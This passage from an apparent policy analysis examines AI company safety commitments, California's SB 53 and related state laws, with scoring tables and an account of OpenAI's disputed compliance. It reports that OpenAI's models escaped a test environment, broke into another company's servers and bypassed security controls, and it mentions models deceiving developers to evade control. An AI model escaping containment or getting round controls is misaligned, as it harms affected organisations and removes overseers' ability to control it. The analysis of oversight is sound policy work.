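| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with the government | 2 |
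| Empower trust and safety teams | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 |

Companies scored lowest on securing model weights, averaging 17%, and next lowest on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, averaging 34%. The second score is harder to excuse, because secrecy may help protect model weights, whereas a company that pays people to find flaws should want them to know about the reward.

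The strongest result, 92% for labelling generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models got those points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

A zero in this study means that the company did not publish enough evidence to earn the point. OpenAI missed five points. Two were for reporting the model's limitations and its appropriate uses, and these count against the company because they fall under the only commitment that promised publication. The other three concerned insider threats, trust and safety teams, and public education, and OpenAI may have done some of that work without publishing enough evidence. Earning a point also does not prove good conduct overall. Meta earned a point for protecting children by working with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual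 exploitation.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, averaging 74% compared with 41% for the rest. In the transparency index they finished in the middle, well behind IBM, which scored 53% in this assessment. Most of them earned a point for sharing information about risks because they were members, but one indicator in 30 accounts for only about three percentage points of the gap. More likely, they did better because the White House asked mainly about safety and security, which the Forum works on, and hardly at all about training data or energy use.

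The White House set up no way to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies carried them out. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months on what they did for each commitment and whether they would have done it anyway. Unless companies disclose what they would have done anyway, readers can't tell from even a high score whether the promise had any effect. For example, every company reported its model's capabilities, but companies had a commercial reason to do so anyway, since capabilities help sell a model.

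### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a promise that is easier to check. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each agreed to publish a safety framework for severe risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that four more companies joined later and that 12 companies have published frameworks.

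METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names ten of the original 16 signatories, including Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI. Five or six of the original signatories are therefore missing from its count of 12. Because the signatories promised to publish their frameworks, these absences count as "not done", unless a company has published one since METR compiled its undated count. Some signatories may no longer build frontier models and so have little need for a framework, but they could briefly say so.

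Nobody seems to have produced a matching count of the companies that followed their frameworks. That would require evidence from inside each company, such as whether staff ran the promised tests on time and whether a bad result changed a decision.

Companies' release decisions occasionally become public. OpenAI dropped the release of a new Astra model in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Parks (2026), in *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*. Cancelling a release costs money, so it is better evidence of restraint than a published policy. But this cancellation followed a summer of embarrassing incidents and came in the same month that California opened an investigation of OpenAI, so it is a poor guide to how the company would act without outside scrutiny.

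### What California's law changed

California's frontier AI law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties fall on developers whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. IBM's Granite 3.0 8B was trained with less than a hundredth of the threshold computation.

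A large developer must now:

- write a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, publish it and follow it
- publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators by the time it releases a new frontier model
- explain any important change to the framework within 30 days
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular confidential summaries of the risks from its own use of its models
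- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with certain weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

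A developer can include the required summary in its system card, so publishing the card weeks after releasing a frontier model may break the law. In 2025, a developer risked only criticism for doing this. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 lets each company choose its own tests and danger thresholds, and the state then holds the company to them. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which also applies when a company fails to follow its own framework (AGORA's copy of the law, 2025). An earlier draft allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A fine of that size is unlikely to stop a valuable release, though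 the publicity around a lawsuit might.

This design gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague, because the attorney general can enforce a precise promise much more easily than one to "consider appropriate safeguards." A company can also weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that a federal law should let agencies set standards and enforce them. That would remove the incentive to be vague, but officials would have to write good standards for a technology that changes every few months.

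### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have copied much of California's law. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the three states' definitions, requirements and enforcement as nearly identical. The dates below come from KPMG and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the computing thresholds come from Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

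| Rules | Training computation covered | Start | Main feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | The company must follow its own published framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2027 | Closely matches California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Over 10²⁶ operations | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Adds a yearly independent audit of large developers |
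| European Union, code of practice | Over 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the AI Act | August 2025 for the Act's duties | A voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |

The audit requirement is the most important difference. New York's legislature passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiations that industry heavily influenced, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. Illinois auditors will check whether a company kept to its own standards, so they may catch a company that breaks a demanding promise but easily pass one with an undemanding framework.

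### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, as SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each kind, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

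In September the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times, when it released the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune that companies are free to choose their rules but then have to follow them.

OpenAI should have assigned 12 tiers, one for each of four kinds of risk in each of three releases. Nolan and Forlini report that the system cards contain none, but staff may have assigned them internally. If staff never assigned the tiers, OpenAI may have broken its duty to follow the framework. If they assigned them but kept them private, it may have broken its duty to summarise the assessments and their results by release day.

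OpenAI replied that it is "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the new document explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This is a reasonable answer to part of the allegation, because the GPT-6 Astra card rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity under the older framework, which gives readers at least as much information as a tier would. OpenAI could argue that the law requires the assessment rather than the label.

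The reply is weakest on loss of control, which the Midas Project says the older framework doesn't assess. The Astra card includes dozens of pages of relevant alignment and monitoring tests, but they don't show which tier the model belongs in or which safeguards OpenAI must apply as a result. The omission is also hard to dismiss as a technicality because OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment in July.

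Good faith might not be a sufficient defense for OpenAI in court, because SB 53 makes an exception for inaccurate statements made reasonably and in good faith but not for failing to follow a framework. If a court found one violation per release, the maximum penalty would be $3 million.

The Midas Project's claim is an allegation. The group has no legal power to decide the matter, and no court or regulator appears to have ruled on it.

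### The attorney general's investigation

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI, mainly over the Hugging Face incident. His office opened the investigation in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, at the end of the month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subject as incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models. That description doesn't clearly include the missing tiers, though the office says it is also monitoring the industry's compliance with California law.

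The number of known incidents had grown by then. According to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, OpenAI disclosed on 30 September that it had notified 100 outside organisations about misaligned activity by its models. In some cases the models had bypassed security controls, and in others they may have made an online service unavailable. Bonta said that developers have a legal responsibility to ensure that their models don't carry out or enable cyberattacks, including during testing, and that his office was determining whether OpenAI had failed to meet it. According to Cheng (2026), in *Rob Bonta*, he also said he was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

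A subpoena isn't an accusation, and no lawsuit, settlement or penalty appears to have followed by early December. It can help check promises because the state, unlike an outside scorer, can compel a company to hand over internal records. Records such as dated test results and approvals could move many promises out of the "not shown" category.

### Why the law missed the July incident

Bonta is investigating an event that OpenAI had no duty to report under SB 53, according to the state. The law's definition of a critical safety incident suggests why. It covers four things:

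- someone stealing, altering or gaining access to a model's weights, with death or injury as a result
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

OpenAI's models broke out of a test and into another company's servers, but nobody is known to have been hurt, and the known damage didn't approach $1 billion. The deception clause comes closest to covering the incident, but it applies only if a model deceives its developer, so an escape alone isn't enough. It also excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

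The legislature chose this narrow scope. The analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that limits some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom made a mistake in vetoing Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, and signing a narrower one.

A narrow definition spares a small state office from reading about every minor fault. But a break-in at another company is more than a minor fault, and officials could learn from it even if nobody died. The public learned of the July incident because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it. If both had kept quiet, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell even the state.

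*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted the state to toughen a law the company had once opposed.

### The case for and against self-regulation

SB 53 combines self-regulation with some state oversight. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) called this approach "trust but verify", and the Carnegie Endowment has since studied how to carry it out. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments may lock in bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Letting companies design their own safeguards and publish the evidence gives officials something to learn from in the meantime. Some contributors to the report now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well, but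 some have a stake in it.

Speed is an advantage of self-regulation. Companies began publishing safety frameworks in September 2023, more than two years before California required any, and Illinois won't require audits until 2028. Companies also have most of the expertise. For example, an official would have struggled to write a useful test for evaluation awareness before developers noticed that their models had it.

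The strongest point in favour of self-regulation is that lawmakers have copied practices that companies developed voluntarily over several years. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, and it allowed system cards to serve as the reports the law requires. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks across several states and abroad. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

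The same finding in SB 53 also states that not all developers report consistently or sufficiently, which is the main argument against relying on companies alone. Companies disclose selectively. All 16 White House signatories reported capabilities, but only one showed that it had a programme against insider threats. Several companies also disclosed less in 2025 than in 2024, and the AI Safety Index marked leading developers down for weakening earlier promises to pause. A company that discloses selectively or weakens its promises breaks no law and usually loses few customers.

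Companies also influence which promises governments ask them to make. In autumn 2026, leading developers agreed to a new nonbinding safety framework with the Trump administration. Duball reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated a draft before the companies met the president. The framework includes independent auditing, a clear improvement on the 2023 commitments. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane said developers would still have to make the new commitments more specific, and vagueness was one of the main faults Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 set.

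Voluntary oversight also depends on employees being free to talk to the overseers. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three confirmed that they had been the company's contact with METR and Redwood Research during their reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and outsiders can't judge whether that is fair. SB 53 might not have protected them, because its whistleblower section covers disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to private evaluators.

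Judging by this record, companies have been good at inventing transparency practices but have not reliably kept them up when disclosure became embarrassing or expensive. That is a reason to let companies draft the rules while somebody else checks compliance. California has mostly put in place the part that lets companies draft the rules. Singer and colleagues acknowledge that the state must still strengthen its evaluation system and ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

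### How to tell whether a law changed anything

A company that publishes more after a law takes effect may be responding to something else, such as customers' demands, a rival's example or a bad score in an index. xAI's first extensive documentation of a Grok model, for example, came seven months after SB 53 took effect. The law may have prompted it, but the timing alone doesn't prove that.

Comparing companies that the law covers with similar ones that it doesn't would be more informative. Suppose that covered companies published a system card by release day for 70% of models in 2025 and 95% in 2026, while the others went from 60% to 80%. These figures are invented, but the calculation would be

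(95 − 70) − (80 − 60) = 5 percentage points

Most of the 25-point improvement would then have happened without the law. The comparison would still be rough, because only a few companies are large enough for the law to cover, and those also get the most attention from journalists and researchers.

Disclosures that bring a company no commercial benefit are better evidence of the law's effect. Few customers would ask why a developer reworded its risk thresholds, so if explanations of such changes became routine only after January 2026, the law would be the most likely cause. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is a modest example. OpenAI says the document shows how its practices fit regulatory requirements, so the law evidently helped to produce it. The Midas Project disputes whether the law also changed how OpenAI assesses its models. One way to find out is to see whether later system cards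 assign the tiers.

A law can also lead companies to make vaguer promises. Researchers could count the specific promises, such as named tests, numerical thresholds and deadlines, in frameworks from before and after January 2026. If covered companies replaced these promises with vaguer language while others did not, that would suggest the covered companies were protecting themselves from enforcement.

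Internal records would be the most direct evidence, such as an email showing that staff delayed a release because the required assessment wasn't ready. The attorney general can obtain such records, but the public may see them only if a case reaches court.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblower reports. Both summaries will use anonymised, aggregated data, so they won't show which companies reported. Even a total of zero incidents would be hard to interpret, because the definition of an incident excluded the most serious one that the public knew about in the summer of 2026.
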